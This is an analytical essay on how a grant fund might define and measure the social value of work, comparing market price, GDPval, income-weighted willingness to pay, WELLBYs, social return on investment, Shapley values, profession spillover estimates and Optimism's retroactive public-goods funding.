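If there is a pattern, it is unclear why nobody has written it down. Tsu reports an objection from the philosopher Jay Garfield, who argued that people have limited minds and could only learn a short, clear pattern. But such a pattern should be easy to state, and no one has produced a convincing one even for "game".

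Language suggests Garfield is wrong about this. Most five-year-olds speak their first language fluently, but almost no adult can state its rules. *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* takes more than 1,800 pages to describe what English speakers do without thinking. Garfield could answer that children are born with much of the ability they need and learn only the rest.

Some arithmetic supports that answer. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information. A trustee who learned what is valuable only from 10,000 such verdicts could single out a rule of at most 10,000 bits, which is about 1,250 characters of ordinary text, or roughly 200 words. So any rule people learn from verdicts alone must be fairly short. But people can already feel pain, boredom, sympathy and resentment before anyone teaches them about social value, and they hear reasons as well as verdicts. The whole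 rule, written for a reader without those feelings and reasons, would have to spell them out, which could take any number of pages. McDowell's observer is in much the same position, which may be why his example seems plausible to many people.

In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Marcello Guarini (2010) calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short and simple enough for people to reason with consciously. A principle that filled 1,000 volumes of an encyclopaedia would not be surveyable, and he suspects that even one volume would be too long. But he points out that a principle too long for people might still be useful to a computer. Debian 4.0, a free operating system, had over 200 million lines of code, which he estimates would fill about 1,000 printed volumes.

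An optimiser could therefore use a definition that no trustee could read, but the trustees could test it only by sampling its verdicts, and would know little about the cases they had not sampled. They also couldn't explain a decision to a disappointed applicant, because, as Guarini says, an unsurveyable account of why two cases differ can't play a part in giving and asking for reasons.

### Replacing the concept

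Rudolf Carnap instead proposed replacing a vague concept with a better one, which he called "explication" in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The replacement is neither true nor false, but it can be more or less useful. It should be close enough to the old concept to do its job in most cases, be exact, help people state general laws, and be as simple as those other aims allow. His example was "fish", which in everyday speech once covered whales. Zoologists restricted the word to cold-blooded animals with gills, which excluded whales but let them say many more things that were true of all fish.

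Jens Jørund Tyssedal (2025), in *What is Work?*, does something similar for "work". He wants a concept that will help people discuss how to share work fairly and whether it might one day disappear. He rejects pay as the defining feature because it leaves out housework, and effort because a hiker may use more energy than a museum receptionist on a quiet day. He also rejects defining work as the opposite of leisure, because some people would freely choose to do their jobs.

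Tyssedal also rejects the idea that work must contribute to the good of others. If it had to, Robinson Crusoe's labour would become work only when he had a companion to share the results, and cleaning a house would be work for a parent but not for someone who lives alone. He ends by defining work as activity that is "instrumental and intermediary to satisfy needs and wants". "Intermediary" means one step away from the satisfaction itself, which may come later or go to somebody else. This separates cooking from eating, since one person can cook for another but can't eat for them, which is why there is a question of who should cook.

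Tyssedal accepts that the definition departs from ordinary speech. Making a cup of tea counts as work, and so does smiling at someone who appreciates it. The completely pointless jobs that Graeber described do not count, though Tyssedal says anyone who needs to include them can add them back. Samuel Clark, in *Good Work*, refuses to define work because he doubts that things with a history have precise definitions. He is content to call digging ditches and filling them in again work if that is how somebody avoids starvation. The two philosophers use the word for different purposes, so we don't need to choose between them.

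Tyssedal's definition also shows how much easier "work" is to define than "social value". He requires work to benefit somebody, but the benefits need not exceed the harms. The fraudster is therefore working, since his calls are a means to things he wants, but establishing this answers none of the questions that troubled the trustees.

The trustees could still try to explicate social value, by choosing an exact concept that agrees with their clear judgements and using it as the target. But they might then be maximising something other than social value. P. F. Strawson made a general objection of this kind to Carnap in 1963, comparing explication to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

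Carnap's supporters can fairly reply that sometimes people had no clear judgement under the old concept for the new one to contradict. People in the same room disagree about whether it is warm, but temperature is exact, and people now trust a thermometer over their own skin when they want to know whether a child has a fever. Something similar might be true of the childminder and the mathematician. If people have no settled judgement about which is more valuable, a definition that puts one of them first can't be wrong for contradicting it.

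But people trust thermometers partly because temperature predicts so much else, such as when water will boil and how far a rail will expand. People would need some comparable reason to trust a score for social value, and it is hard to say what the tests would be. The purpose of a definition matters too. Nobody is misled when Tyssedal's definition of work includes making a cup of tea. But a ministry told to maximise the amount of work in the country, as he defines it, could do very well by paying people to make tea for one another all day. Carnap allowed a replacement to differ from the old concept if it gained enough in exactness or simplicity. That trade-off is reasonable for a scientist who wants general laws, but dangerous for an optimiser, because the highest scores may occur exactly where the two concepts differ.

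### No definition, a long one or several

When people say that nobody can define social value, they may mean that no definition exists, that one exists but is very long, or that several good definitions conflict. Each possibility would leave the trustees in quite a different position.

Taken strictly, the claim that no definition exists is hard to believe, because for any finite set of options a table with a verdict for each pair would be a definition. The claim has to be that nothing shorter than such a table would get new cases right. As Tsu notes, McDowell says only that the actions a moral word covers need not share a pattern, while Jackson, Pettit and Smith say that they must. The trustees' failed repairs are decent evidence that no single sentence will work, but they are little evidence about rules 1,000 volumes long.

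If there is one very long definition, someone with a powerful enough computer could in principle optimise for social value. The difficulty would be getting the definition into the computer and knowing it was the right one. If there are several good definitions, the computer would find the best option under each, but there might be no option that was best under all of them.

One way to tell these last two possibilities apart is to see whether trustees' rankings grow more alike as they discuss more cases. They should if the trustees are all working towards one long rule, but trustees who hold different rules would each become more definite and go on disagreeing. The evidence from peer review fits several rules better than one, because experts ranked the same strong proposals differently, though perhaps they only needed more time. People might also share one rule that covers nurses, fraudsters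 and duplicate libraries, but have several for other cases. The trustees could then safely reject the second library, which comes last under all the rules, but better drafting would not settle which of the other three applications to fund.

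## Choosing what to count: price, preference or wellbeing

To rank the childminder, the library and the mathematician, the trustees need a unit for measuring how much good each would do. Economists have mostly used money, either the price people pay for something or the most they would be willing to pay. Some governments now also measure wellbeing directly. The trustees could apply any of these units more consistently than they could apply their intuition, but the ranking would depend on which unit they chose.

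### Market price

Long before national statistics existed, economists argued about which work added to a nation's wealth. In the 1750s and 1760s François Quesnay and his followers in France held that only work on the land did, and called manufacturers "sterile". Adam Smith disagreed in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He thought a factory worker's labour was productive because it went into an object that somebody could sell later, while a servant's labour vanished as soon as he performed it. Smith put soldiers, clergymen, lawyers, doctors and opera singers in the same class as servants. He said that their work had its value and deserved its reward, but he wanted to know what made a country richer from one year to the next.

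The childminder and the mathematician are both unproductive by Smith's test. The programmer does produce something that lasts, but nobody can sell it because it is free.

Later economists drew the line elsewhere. Jean-Baptiste Say argued in 1803 that a doctor's advice is a product like any other, except that the patient consumes it as the doctor produces it. Karl Marx thought the distinction depended on the employer, so a singer who sells her own songs is unproductive, but becomes productive when an impresario hires her to make a profit. By 1890 Alfred Marshall thought it would be best to call all labour productive unless it failed to achieve its aim, a definition that includes the work of the telephone fraudster whenever he succeeds in deceiving someone.

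The question returned in the 1930s, when Simon Kuznets prepared the first official estimates of American national income. He warned the Senate in 1934 that a nation's welfare could hardly be inferred from them. In 1937 he said he would like estimates to exclude activity that did people a disservice, judged by "a more enlightened social philosophy than that of an acquisitive society". He would have subtracted spending on arms, most advertising and much financial speculation, as well as costs that people bear only because of how they live, such as the cost of the underground railways that take them to work.

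The official statisticians decided against this. During the Second World War the American government needed to know how much the economy could produce and how much of that could go to the army, so a total that left out weapons would have been no use. Milton Gilbert and his colleagues at the Department of Commerce told Kuznets in 1948 that the accounts were meant to measure output, not welfare. Counting market transactions was also more practical, because two statisticians with opposite politics can look up the same prices and reach the same total, but they would probably disagree about how much advertising is a disservice.

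This did not remove all value judgements from the accounts. International rules now include sales of illegal drugs, because the buyer and seller both agree to them, but exclude theft, because the victim doesn't. National income rises when parents pay a childminder, but not when a grandmother looks after the same children for free.

If the trustees count only what customers pay, the childminder ranks first, because parents pay fees and nobody pays for the library or the theorem. If they count wages instead, all the applications tie, including the one for the duplicate library.

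### "Economically valuable" work

OpenAI has long aimed to build AI systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). To measure progress towards that goal, its researchers had to decide which work it covers. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American gross domestic product. From each sector they took the five mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation qualified as computer-based if an AI model classified at least 60 per cent of its tasks as digital, with important and frequent tasks given more weight.

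This produced a list of 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task would take an expert seven hours on average. The researchers priced each task by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage.

A task's value in GDPval is therefore roughly the cost of hiring someone to do it. By that measure, maintaining the original library and building the duplicate are worth the same if they take equally long. The method excludes childminders because their work is physical, and mathematicians because there are too few of them for their total wages to be large.

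For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a human's work with an AI model's. They were not told which was which, but could sometimes guess because one model occasionally mentioned its own name. Each comparison took over an hour. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 paper, matched or beat the human in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. Two experts agreed 71 per cent of the time, which is reasonable for work where style and layout matter, but two people choosing at random would agree about half the time.

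The experts also judged only the quality of the work, and nobody asked whether the task was worth doing. For example, a lawyer could rightly prefer the better written of two letters designed to frighten tenants out of their homes.

Models have improved since, and OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The newest results are harder to interpret. OpenAI published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). OpenAI said the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2, an internal follow-up, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), which reports the comparison, gives no score for either model. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing company, runs its own version of the benchmark and found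 GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points behind OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the older model would win about 56 per cent of comparisons.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) think choosing work by its share of the economy is a mistake. Their rival benchmark covers the fields where they expect AI to earn the most, including chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. So even people who agree to measure value in money can disagree about whether to count what employers pay now or what AI customers will pay later. Either measure could help an investor, but the trustees would learn little from either about which applicant does more good.

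### Willingness to pay

The price of something shows what buyers pay, but not how much they gain. Somebody who would have paid £50 for a £20 dictionary is £30 better off for buying it. Economists therefore often measure a benefit by the most that people would give up to have it, which they infer from people's choices or ask about in surveys. This lets them value things that have no price, such as a free library. But what people will pay for something depends on how much money they have as well as on how much they want it.

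Suppose a plumber has one free hour on a Sunday in January. A man with an income of £160,000 would pay £400 to have his garden fountain fixed in time for a party. A woman with an income of £10,000 has a sick baby and a broken boiler, and would pay £100, which is all she has left that month. If the plumber's hour goes to the person with the highest willingness to pay, he mends the fountain.

An income weight corrects for this by counting a poor person's pound for more than a rich person's. A common formula is

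weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^η

where η, the Greek letter eta, describes how quickly extra money loses importance as people get richer. With a reference income of £40,000 and η equal to 1, the woman's weight is 4 and the man's is 0.25. Her £100 now counts as £400 and his £400 counts as £100, so the plumber mends the boiler. The 2022 edition of the Treasury's Green Book used 1.3 for η, which widens the gap to about £606 against £66. The boiler wins whenever η is above 0.5.

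Setting η to zero, which gives every pound the same weight, is also a choice. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) makes a similar point about social welfare functions, the rules economists use to turn information about individuals into a ranking for society. Many of these functions take a weighted average of each person's benefit, and equal weights still express a view about how benefits should be shared.

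The economist Arnold Harberger objected in 1978 that income weights could approve very wasteful projects. With the weights of 4 and 0.25, a scheme that took £15 from the man and delivered £1 to the woman would pass even if the other £14 were lost in administration, because her gain would count as £4 and his loss as £3.75. This is a good reason to prefer cash transfers where they are available, since even a badly run tax system would get more than £1 of the £15 to her. But a tax on the fountain's owner would not come in time to mend the boiler, so somebody still has to decide where the plumber goes.

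For the fund, the choice of η can decide the result. Suppose the parents of the five children would pay £4,000 a year per child for four years, or £80,000 in all, and two million programmers would each pay 10p a year for two years to keep the library going, or £400,000 in all. Suppose also that the parents have half the reference income and the programmers have twice the reference income. With η at 1, the childminder's total rises to £160,000 and the library's falls to £200,000, so the library still wins. With η at 1.3, the totals are about £197,000 and £162,000, and the childminder wins. The mathematician scores nothing either way, because nobody knows what to offer for a theorem with no known use.

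Willingness to pay also takes people's wants as they are, so it would credit the phone game that many players later regret. The argument for income weights depends on something other than money, since the woman's pound is given more weight for the difference it makes to her life. In 2008, Richard Layard and colleagues estimated η at 1.26 by comparing people's incomes with their reported happiness or satisfaction. If researchers can measure happiness and satisfaction, why should the trustees use money at all?

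### Wellbeing

The Treasury's 2021 wellbeing guidance, which supplements the Green Book, uses the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. One WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction for one year. Surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 for "not at all" to 10 for "completely". To calculate a project's total, officials multiply the number of people affected by the average change in points and by the number of years it lasts.

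If the childminder makes ten parents 0.3 points more satisfied for four years, that comes to 12 WELLBYs. The guidance values each at £13,000 in 2019 prices, so the benefit is worth £156,000. Its range is £10,000 to £16,000 per WELLBY. The lower figure comes from converting the official value of a year in good health into points of life satisfaction, and the upper one from how much extra income people need to become one point more satisfied. A point counts the same for everyone, so the method needs no income weights.

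This sum leaves out the children, because they are too young to answer the question. The library's effect is even harder to measure. If it makes two million people 0.00001 points more satisfied for two years, it produces 40 WELLBYs, far more than the childminder. But answers vary by about two points from one person to another, so a survey would need several hundred billion respondents to detect such a small effect reliably, more people than have ever lived. The mathematics would add WELLBYs mainly through the mathematician's own enjoyment of it.

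WELLBYs also depend on people using the scale in much the same way. Two people with equally good lives might answer 7 and 9 because one of them never gives top marks. That matters less if the trustees look only at changes, as long as each person keeps using the scale in the same way. But one person's step from 7 to 8 could still be a bigger improvement than another's, or than their own step from 4 to 5.

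Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in 2019 that a comparison of average wellbeing can reverse depending on how survey answers correspond to wellbeing. Suppose everyone in one town answers 6, while in another half answer 3 and half answer 8. The first town has the higher average answer, 6 against 5.5. But if wellbeing is the square of the answer, so that each step up the scale adds more than the last, the first town averages 36 and the second 36.5. We can't tell from the answers alone which town has the higher average wellbeing.

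Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied in 2020 that many findings would reverse only if people used the scale very unevenly, which they thought implausible. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2023) tested scale use more directly by asking roughly 3,350 people questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. They found that people used the scale in substantially different ways, and that correcting for this changed some results about wellbeing but not others. So the trustees could reasonably rely on a large, well-measured effect on life satisfaction, but should be cautious when two projects have similar effects or help very different people.

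### Value judgements inside a measurement

Even a perfect survey would not settle whether life satisfaction is the right thing to measure. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova discusses the finding that long commutes are associated with lower wellbeing. Researchers can test this empirically, but they must first decide what wellbeing is, which depends partly on what makes a life good. She calls the finding a "mixed claim", a claim about causes or correlations in which the definition of at least one variable contains a value judgement.

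One response is to take the judgement out. In 1961 Ernest Nagel distinguished between endorsing an ideal and estimating how far something meets it, and thought that scientists should only do the second. They could report that long commutes reduce wellbeing if wellbeing means life satisfaction, and leave others to decide whether it does. This seems a good way to report evidence to the trustees, who could all accept that the childminder produces 12 WELLBYs without agreeing that WELLBYs are what matters.

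Alexandrova answers that somebody still has to choose which "ifs" to study, since researchers can't test every theory of wellbeing, including the view that it consists in knowledge of God. Nor can anyone settle the values at the start and leave the rest to scientists, because new questions of value keep coming up, such as whether a parent's involvement in a child's life is healthy. Scientists also learn about values from facts. For example, psychologists who have studied children in orphanages have better reasons than most people for thinking that attachment is part of a good childhood. Nagel's method also doesn't provide a target for optimisation. An optimiser can't maximise "life satisfaction, if that is what wellbeing is", so somebody has to commit to an account of wellbeing first.

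Alexandrova's own solution is to keep mixed claims, but have researchers state the values they have assumed and check whether the finding depends on them. In *Value-Added Science*, she gives the example of unemployment, which seems to harm every aspect of a person's life, so researchers can call it bad for wellbeing without settling what wellbeing is. Income is less straightforward. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that, above about $75,000 a year, more money made Americans rate their lives more highly but did not make them feel better from day to day. Later work by Kahneman and others found that daily happiness keeps rising with income for most people, so the conflict may be smaller than it looked. Where a finding depends on the definition, Alexandrova wants experts and the people affected to discuss which measure to use.

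She is particularly worried that researchers don't notice they are making a choice. A civil servant told her that a Treasury economist had insisted, "Cost–benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

### Who chooses the measure

Thoma (2023), in *Social Science, Policy and Democracy*, argues that putting the choice of measure to a public vote doesn't solve the problem. She imagines parents who let their children choose a holiday and give them a dossier about the options. One child cares only about swimming, but her brothers care about ice cream, and the dossier is full of facts about ice cream. Even if the children had voted on what it should cover, she would be at a disadvantage in the discussion because she couldn't find out which places suited her or look for a compromise. Similarly, citizens who disagree with the values in an official measure don't have good figures to use when arguing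 for a different policy or holding a government to account.

Her main example is inflation. The headline British index weights households by how much they spend, so richer ones count for more. Suppose one household spends £80,000 a year and its prices rise by 2 per cent, while another spends £20,000 and its prices rise by 8 per cent. Inflation is 3.2 per cent if households are weighted by spending, but 5 per cent if each counts equally. Campaigners against poverty complained that the official figure hid what was happening to the poorest, and in 2022 the Office for National Statistics announced further indices, including one that counts every household equally.

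Thoma wants governments to publish several measures routinely. New Zealand's Treasury reports on 12 aspects of life, such as health, housing and cultural identity, without adding them up. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has an online index covering 11 aspects, which lets users set their own weights and see how the ranking of countries changes.

The best argument for a single measure is that it keeps officials consistent. With several to choose from, an employer can cite a low inflation index when setting wages and a high one when raising prices. Thoma accepts that a health service shouldn't keep changing how it measures benefits, but says this justifies a standard measure only where consistency matters enough, and that researchers should keep publishing the alternatives. She also thinks people would notice if someone picked whichever index suited them. That seems optimistic, since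 noticing wouldn't by itself raise anyone's wages. But a single measure doesn't remove the temptation either, because people can still push for the one that suits them when it is being chosen, and fewer people are watching at that stage.

Publishing several measures would make the fund's discussion fairer but might not end it. One trustee could cite fees or income-weighted willingness to pay in favour of the childminder, and another could cite the unweighted figure in favour of the library. A trustee who values mathematical knowledge for its own sake would be in the same position as the child who wanted to swim, because none of these measures includes that value.

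## How much of the value a piece of work can be credited with

Suppose the trustees settle on a unit and agree that four years of good care for five children is worth £80,000. They still don't know how much good a grant to the childminder would do. A grandmother might have looked after two of the children anyway. The parents deserve some of the credit for how well the children do. And if three of the families came from another childminder, who now has empty places, her loss offsets part of the gain. The children could be equally happy in every case, but the amount of good the childminder's work had done would differ.

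### Social return on investment

Social return on investment, the method many charities use to compare social benefits with costs, has a deduction for each of these problems. In its simplest form the calculation is

return = people × benefit per person × (1 − deadweight) × (1 − attribution) × (1 − displacement) ÷ cost

Deadweight is the share of the benefit that would have happened anyway. Attribution is the share of the remainder that was caused by other people or organisations. Displacement is the share of what is then left that is offset by someone else's loss, as when a trainee gets a job that another applicant would have had.

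Suppose a charity spends £60,000 training 100 unemployed people, and each of them ends up £3,000 better off. The table shows two sets of assumptions about the same course.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| After deadweight | £180,000 (40% deducted) | £120,000 (60% deducted) |
| After attribution | £90,000 (50% deducted) | £48,000 (60% deducted) |
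| After displacement | £81,000 (10% deducted) | £43,200 (10% deducted) |
| Return on each £1 | £1.35 | £0.72 |

With no deductions, every £1 spent would seem to return £5. The course is a modest success in version A and a failure in version B, though the trainees are just as well off in both. The return also depends on how long the benefit lasts. If it continues into a second year at 70 per cent of its first-year level, the return in version A rises to about £2.30, before discounting.

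The charity can measure deadweight if it has more applicants than places. It could pick 100 of 200 applicants at random for training and follow both groups. If 70 of the trainees and 42 of the others find work, then 60 per cent of the trainees who found work would have done so anyway.

Attribution is harder, and analysts often have to choose a figure by judgement. The National Indigenous Australians Agency's *Appendix 5. SROI Filters* deducts 25 per cent if others had "some minor role" in the outcome, 50 per cent if they had a role "to some extent" and 75 per cent if their role was "significant". In version A, these deductions give returns of about £2.03, £1.35 and £0.68. An analyst's choice between the vague terms "to some extent" and "significant" can therefore decide whether the course is judged worth its cost.

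For some decisions, it is also wrong to deduct attribution. Suppose a job centre will help the same people whether or not the course runs, and at no extra cost. Then everything the course adds to the job centre's help is a real gain, and the charity should deduct only deadweight and displacement. The course then returns £2.70 in version A and £1.80 in version B, so it is worth running in both. But without a deduction for attribution, the charity and the job centre could both claim the same trainee's job, and their annual reports would together list more jobs than there are trainees in work.

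### Dividing a joint result

Suppose a programmer's library saves its users £60,000 worth of time. A writer then adds a guide, which is useless without the library but raises the saving to £100,000. The counterfactual rule credits each person with the value that would be lost without them. Without the programmer, users would lose all £100,000, and without the writer they would lose £40,000. The two credits add up to £140,000, although the pair saved users only £100,000.

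In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing credit in which the shares always add up to the total value. If the contributors join one at a time, each adds some amount of value on arrival. A person's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all the possible orders of joining.

| | Programmer | Writer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer joins first | £60,000 | £40,000 | £100,000 |
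| Writer joins first | £100,000 | £0 | £100,000 |
| Shapley value | £80,000 | £20,000 | £100,000 |
| Counterfactual credit | £100,000 | £40,000 | £140,000 |

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that shares out the whole result, gives equal shares to people who contribute equally, gives nothing to anyone who never adds anything, and gives each person the same total whether two projects are counted separately or together. These conditions are attractive for sharing out a prize but less helpful for deciding what to do. If the writer could do £30,000 of good elsewhere, she should still write the guide, because it adds £40,000. If she instead compared the £30,000 with her Shapley value of £20,000, she would leave, and the two of them would achieve £90,000 instead of £100,000.

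The duplicate library shows the problem more clearly. Suppose either copy alone would be worth £400,000 to programmers, and both together would be worth no more. Each copy has a Shapley value of £200,000, so a fund that relied on Shapley values would pay £120,000 for the duplicate. The counterfactual rule correctly gives the duplicate no credit, because the original already exists. However, once both copies exist, the rule gives the original no credit either, so nobody is credited for a service worth £400,000.

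The counterfactual rule can also mislead people who decide separately. Suppose a project worth £100,000 needs £60,000 from each of two funders. If each expects the other to pay, each thinks its own £60,000 will produce £100,000, and together they spend £120,000. They could have avoided this by comparing each grant with its Shapley value of £50,000, or by asking what the two grants achieve together. Because the second check is itself counterfactual, the counterfactual question seems to be the right one for making choices, provided people ask it about the whole decision.

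Both rules need facts that nobody observes. The counterfactual rule requires knowing, for each contributor, what would have happened if that person had not taken part. Calculating the Shapley value requires knowing what every possible group of contributors would have achieved. With 20 contributors there are over a million groups, nearly all of which never existed.

### Six jobs in "A Bit Rich"

The New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, tried to value whole occupations just after the financial crisis. *A Bit Rich* (2009) applied the principles of social return on investment to three highly paid jobs and three badly paid ones.

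| Job | Reported result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| City banker | Destroys £7 for every £1 of value created | The best-paid bankers caused the whole cost of the crisis to Britain |
| Advertising executive | Destroys £11.50 for every £1 of value created | Advertising causes 17% of spending beyond what people need |
| Tax accountant | Destroys £47 for every £1 of value created | The government would have spent the lost tax on universal childcare and parental leave |
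| Nursery worker | Creates £7 to £9.50 for every £1 of pay | Each full-time place lets a parent earn an average wage |
| Hospital cleaner | Creates over £10 for every £1 of pay | Cleaners prevent infections and share the credit for lives that hospitals save |
| Recycling worker | Creates £12 for every £1 of pay | Recycling saves 15 million tonnes of carbon a year |

The results for the well-paid jobs are ratios of harm to benefit, while those for the badly paid jobs are ratios of benefit to wages. The £7 a banker destroys for every £1 he creates therefore can't be compared directly with the £7 a nursery worker creates for every £1 she earns.

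The researchers put the cost of the crisis to the British economy and public finances at £2.7 trillion. They attributed all of it to the few thousand bankers with bonuses above £1 million, at £668 million each, or £33.4 million for every year of a 20-year career. They valued each banker's contribution to economic output, taxes and jobs at £4.7 million a year. In that figure they credited the bankers with only half of the relevant output and taxes, reasonably, because other people helped to produce them. But regulators, mortgage lenders and American banks also contributed to the crisis. If the bankers were held responsible for half of its cost, the ratio of cost to benefit would fall to about 3.5 to 1, and at 14 per cent they would break even.

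The figure for tax accountants is even more sensitive. The researchers took an estimate that tax avoidance costs the government £25 billion a year, and calculated that universal childcare and parental leave paid for with that money would be worth £50 billion. Dividing this among 14,000 accountants gives about £3.6 million of harm each, compared with a salary of £75,000. The calculation leaves out the £25 billion that the clients keep. If a client's pound counted the same as anyone else's, the ratio would fall from 47 to 1 to about 2 to 1. Income weights would put it in between, since they reduce the value of a rich client's pound but don't remove it.

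The value credited to the nursery worker depends on what parents would have done without the nursery. After deductions for siblings and for the nursery's own contribution, the researchers credited each worker with £78,347 a year in parents' earnings, then added her salary of £12,500. They made no deduction for parents who would have found other care. If half the parents would have done so, her return falls from about £7.30 to £4.10 for every £1 of pay. The higher figure of £9.50 adds her share of the savings Britain might make if universal childcare reduced social problems as much as the researchers hoped.

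The advertising figures also contain a mistake, or at least an unexplained step. The report gives £1.2 million of harm and £370,156 of benefit for each person in the industry, which is a ratio of about 3 to 1, not 11.5 to 1.

The New Economics Foundation said it wanted to draw attention to the gap between pay and value and was not aiming for precision. Its results make it hard to believe that pay is a good measure of what people contribute. But they don't support a ranking of the six jobs, because a reasonable change to one assumption can change a job's result by more than the differences between the jobs' results.

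### Spillovers by profession

In economics, a spillover, or externality, is an effect on other people that a worker's pay does not reflect. To study whether income tax could move talented people into more useful work, Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2015), in *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, collected estimates of the spillovers from 11 skilled professions in the United States. They expressed each profession's total spillover as a share of all income in the economy. Dividing that share by the profession's share of income gives the spillover for each dollar its members earn.

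| Profession | Spillover as share of all income | Per $1 earned | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | +16.7% | +$9.30 | What people would pay for the extra years of life that medical research provides |
| Teaching | +7.3% | +$2.30 | Extra earnings from a year of schooling, minus teachers' pay |
| Engineering | +0.6% | +$0.15 | Comparison of countries with more and fewer engineering students |
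| Law | −0.2% | −$0.10 | The same comparison for law students |
| Finance | −1.4% | −$0.33 | Extra fees that investors pay to funds that try to beat the market |
| Management; consulting and IT | 0 | 0 | Studies suggesting that pay roughly matches what people add |
| Arts; medicine; property; sales | 0 | 0 | No usable estimate |

Lockwood and colleagues enter zero wherever the literature has no clear answer, because they assume that people who benefit from someone's work will usually find a way to pay for it. Doctors and estate agents both score zero because nobody had measured either. The remaining 82 per cent of workers, including childminders and hospital cleaners, are grouped as "Other", which also scores zero.

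The research figure is the largest and the least certain. It credits researchers with longer lives and gives no credit to the doctors and nurses who treated the patients, but it also leaves out the benefits of all research outside medicine. Lockwood and colleagues report two other methods. One uses the economic returns to research and development and gives 5.4 per cent of income. The other counts only what universities add to the profits of nearby firms and gives 2.7 per cent. So the spillover could be $9.30, $3 or $1.50 for each dollar a researcher earns. The teaching figure similarly credits teachers with everything a pupil gains from a year at school, including whatever came from the pupil's own effort.

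These differences matter a great deal to an optimiser. In the model, the best possible income tax raises welfare by only 1.2 per cent compared with having no income tax. A research subsidy raises it by more than 40 times as much, so an optimiser would put most of its effort into the profession whose value is least certain. Lockwood and colleagues recommend caution about subsidies of that size, partly because people might game them. In the abstract of the published version, Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2017) still say that taxes and subsidies aimed at particular professions would do far more than a general income tax.

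A person choosing a career needs a different number. 80,000 Hours' *Which professions are paid too much given their value to society?* (2017) used a 2016 draft of the same paper, averaged the rival estimates and converted them into dollars per job. It reported +$950,440 a year for a researcher, +$130,706 for a teacher and −$104,000 for someone in finance. The researcher's figure seems too high because it divides by 1.1 per cent, which is research's share of workers in the 2015 draft, rather than by its share of income, 1.8 per cent. Using the income share would lower the figure to roughly $580,000.

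Even a correct average would overstate what one more researcher adds. 80,000 Hours points out that the most valuable projects probably already have people working on them. A new recruit also makes the job market slightly more crowded, so someone else may take another job. If her arrival increases the number of researchers by 0.4, and each extra researcher adds half as much as the average one, her counterfactual contribution is about $116,000 a year, before counting any good the displaced person does elsewhere.

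Both studies found that finance does harm, but they measured different harms. The New Economics Foundation counted the damage from the 2008 financial crisis but not the fees that savers pay. Lockwood and colleagues counted the fees, but their data were from 2005 and so could not have included the crisis. Only the New Economics Foundation estimated the value of childcare, and it found a very large benefit.

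### Optimism's retroactive funding

Optimism is a network that makes transactions on the Ethereum blockchain cheaper. Like the fund's free library, much of the software it depends on earns its developers little or nothing. In 2021 Optimism began paying for such work after it was done, under the slogan "impact = profit". The argument was that people can agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be useful.

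Optimism Foundation's *RetroPGF* defines impact as the value a contributor has created for the Optimism Collective, the community that governs the network. Profit is the value the contributor has taken out of it in fees, grants or earlier rewards, before costs. Voters are supposed to award the difference. If a tool has created 100 units of value and its author has already received 30, she should get another 70. Only past results count, so voters should ignore how many hours the author worked and how much she needs the money.

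This is narrower than social value, because a benefit to someone outside the Collective doesn't count. The framework also leaves the hardest part to the voters, because it has no method for deciding what would have happened without a project, or how to divide the credit when one tool relies on another. Voters also disagreed about whether venture capital should count as profit. The Optimism Foundation said it was not profit, since investors receive part of the company in return, but let voters take it into account.

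In the early rounds, voters known as badgeholders decided how much each project should receive. The second round clearly fell short of the scheme's own standard. BanklessDAO's *The hOPe Series* reports the Foundation's finding that, as in the first round, "high impact" projects received little more than "moderate impact" ones.

The third round offered 30 million OP, the network's token, to about 640 projects. A voter who spent 20 minutes on each would have needed more than 200 hours. One of the roughly 150 voters wrote in the *RetroPGF Round 3 Feedback Thread* that the task was overwhelming, and feared that most people had relied on lists made by a few. In *Joan's RPGF3 Reflections*, a voter with 256 projects on her ballot says she relied mostly on subjective judgement. Another contributor to the *Feedback Thread* complained that famous projects received too much and that people naturally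 voted for their friends.

Optimism's *RetroPGF 3 Learnings & Reflections* accepted much of this. It said the round was too broad and voters had no standard measures for comparing projects. Less than a fifth of the money had gone to projects that directly generated transaction fees for the network. Whether that was an error depends on whether impact means revenue, which the definition did not specify.

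By Season 7, in 2025, Optimism's citizens were voting on formulas to score projects instead of judging the projects themselves. The formulas for applications that cerv1.eth put to the vote in *Retro Funding S7* were meant to reward use of the network, growth in the money people deposited there, and support for moving between connected networks. This made the scores consistent and saved voters a great deal of reading. But counting transactions doesn't show whether users would have made them anyway with a different application. After the third round, one contributor to the *Feedback Thread* had already said that teams were building for the numbers voters liked, at the expense of work such as introducing new people to the network.

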